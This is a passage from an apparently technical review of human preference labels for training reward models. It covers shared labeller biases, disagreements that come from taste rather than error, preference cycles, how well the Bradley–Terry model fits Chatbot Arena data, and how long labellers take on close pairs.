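The theorems apply least well when many labellers err in the same direction. The label counts for linear rewards depend on errors cancelling as labels accumulate. If labellers overvalue length, more labels make the estimate for the length feature more precise, but it converges to the wrong value. Majority voting hides this bias by making the labels look more consistent.

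The evidence for particular shared errors is mixed. For order of presentation, Wang, Zeng and colleagues report an average preference of −0.003 on a scale from −3 (first response much better) to 3, so labellers overall favoured neither position. The average for code was −0.128, a small lean towards the first response, but too large to be chance with 8,857 pairs. This lean may have arisen because stronger models happened to appear first more often.

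Labellers may also share the error of favouring responses that agree with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested for this in the English part of Community Alignment, a dataset published by Zhang, Milli and colleagues. The chosen response was more agreeable than a rejected one in 16.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 15.7%, so this bias is nearly absent there.

Length is harder to judge. Zhang, Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that found an overall bias towards long responses, but also find that individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. Favouring longer responses is an error only if shorter ones would serve people better, and preference labels alone can't establish that.

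Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistent labellers tend to err in the same direction. On PluriHarms's 100-point scale, the more consistent half of the labellers rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, and removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This is strong evidence that the choice of labellers matters, but weaker evidence of a shared bias. Random ratings average 50, so if most of the prompts are clearly harmful, careless answers would lower the average even without any bias.

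### Taste or mistake

When two labellers disagree, both may be right about what they want. Zhang, Wang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
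| Factual or other errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Only the last row, where one labeller notices a flaw and another misses it or thinks it unimportant, looks like noise in the theorems' sense. The researchers judged the causes and agreed with each other only moderately (kappa just under 0.6). Even so, most of these disputes would be mistakes only if they had badly misjudged the causes.

People can disagree over values as well as style. Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and picked one of four language model responses to each. The researchers had selected two of the four to represent opposing values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning. Preferences varied widely within every country.

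Ordinary preference data can miss this variation. When the researchers sampled four responses from a language model in the usual way, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged over models. Asking the model for four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. Labellers can't disagree about responses they never see, so a high agreement rate may reflect a narrow set of responses more than shared preferences among the labellers.

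Under this kind of disagreement, majority voting measures which group is larger. Extra votes make the count more precise but don't change the minority's preferences. The bits in the table above also mean something different, because a label may reliably report one person's taste but poorly predict another's. The label counts for reward learning assume that all labellers share a single set of weights. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) note in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that if every labeller has their own weights, the Bradley–Terry fit converges to a Borda-type ranking instead of to average utility, which causes the distortion described earlier.

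Having several people judge the same pairs twice could separate taste from momentary noise. If they agree with their own earlier answers no more often than with other people's, there is little room for stable differences in taste. If they agree with themselves much more often, taste explains much of the disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that widely used datasets rarely include repeat judgements of the same output by the same person. The 68% repeat rate can't be used for this comparison because it comes from different people and different pairs than the agreement rates.

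### Cycles

A reward function can't represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In terms of probabilities, the mildest requirement is weak stochastic transitivity: if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A must beat C at least half the time. The Bradley–Terry model implies this, as does every other model that gives each option a single score.

Feng and colleagues are among the few to have looked for cycles in people's judgments of text. For each question, they counted how many of the 30 verdicts (15 pairs, each judged twice) would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. The average was 2.2 for the easy set and 6.5 for the hard set.

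Most of these changes are needed because the two verdicts on a pair conflict, not because of cycles. Each conflict requires changing at least one verdict, which accounts for 2.2 changes per question in the easy set and 5.0 in the hard set. Almost no other changes are needed in the easy set, and about 1.5 more per question are needed in the hard set.

Chance could produce much of the remaining 1.5. If each labeller errs independently 21% of the time, which fits the hard set's agreement rate, both pick the worse answer on about 4% of pairs, which could force up to 1.3 changes per question. Ties are another possible cause, because a labeller who can't see the small difference between A and B, or between B and C, may see the larger one between A and C. The measure counts this as a violation, although the choices are consistent with giving each answer a single score.

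Even a real cycle in these data wouldn't mean that any one person has circular preferences, because the verdicts came from different people. Suppose three labellers rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each labeller is consistent, yet A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by two votes to one. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that a mixture of consistent rankings can also explain cycles in the choices of language models.

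Xing found slightly more cyclic variation in Chatbot Arena votes than sampling noise would produce. Using a much larger set of votes from the same website, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* that models which allow cycles predict new votes hardly any better than models that don't. So cycles probably reduce a reward model's accuracy only slightly, at least when the options are whole language models and the votes cover many prompts.

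Where majorities form a cycle, more votes only confirm it, and the theorems on sorting don't apply because there is no true order to find. Proving that a dataset has no cycles is also hard. In *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, Toyoda (2026) points out that failing to detect violations isn't evidence of their absence, and proposes a test that could supply such evidence. Toyoda's simulations use 100 to 900 comparisons per pair, but preference datasets usually have one to five.

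### Does the logistic curve fit?

If the Bradley–Terry model is right, the log-odds between two options can be calculated from their results against other options. Bakshi and colleagues tested this on 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes about 129 language models. For each pair, they compared the log-odds in direct contests with the log-odds implied by the two models' results against shared opponents. A perfect fit would give a slope of 1, and the slope for unrelated language models was 0.99. A model based on the normal curve might well have passed a similar test.

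The fit is worse for models that resemble each other. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive contests, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Overall, log-odds between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as large as the scores predicted. Bakshi and colleagues favour the explanation that near-copies share most of their qualities, so the comparison depends on the few details in which they differ, which people can judge more reliably. Xing's account of limited attention predicts the opposite result for pairs that are hard to tell apart.

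Voters also called ties more often between versions of one model (44%) than between unrelated models (35%). Counting each tie as half a win for each side reduces the factor from 1.37 to 1.19, which is probably closer to what a developer would see if labellers had to pick a winner.

Two responses from the same policy are near-copies of this kind. If the pattern holds for them, the link is steeper for these pairs, and a label near a tie gives 1.4 to 1.9 times as much information about the reward difference. The label counts would fall accordingly. But a reward model that assumes one slope for all pairs would exaggerate the differences between similar responses by 19–37%, and extra labels wouldn't correct this. Bakshi and colleagues present the extension to reward models only as a hypothesis, because their scores describe whole models, not individual responses.

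### Close pairs take longer

Comparisons are harder when the two options are similar in quality, although similar wording may make them easier. Conflicting verdicts were more than twice as common in Feng and colleagues' hard set as in their easy one. *STATe-of-Thoughts* also found that people were more consistent when comparing arguments that differed widely in persuasiveness. Both results favour smooth comparisons over a fixed error rate.

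Close pairs also take longer to compare. The graduate students averaged 7.3 minutes on an easy comparison and 10.4 minutes on a hard one. Some of the extra time may be spent reading, if Gemini's answers are longer than those of the small models in the easy set.

The drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decisions in psychology, predicts both effects. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough, which happens sooner when the difference in value is larger. The choice probabilities follow the logistic curve exactly. The model also implies that a tie takes about twice as long on average as a pair with a logit of 4. A tie gives 14 times as much information about the reward weights per comparison as such a pair, but only about seven times as much per minute of work.

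Echenique and colleagues note that standard preference datasets don't yet record response times, so nobody can test this prediction on them. If the graduate students' times are typical, a selection rule that halves the number of labels by replacing easy pairs with hard ones would cut labelling time by only 29%.
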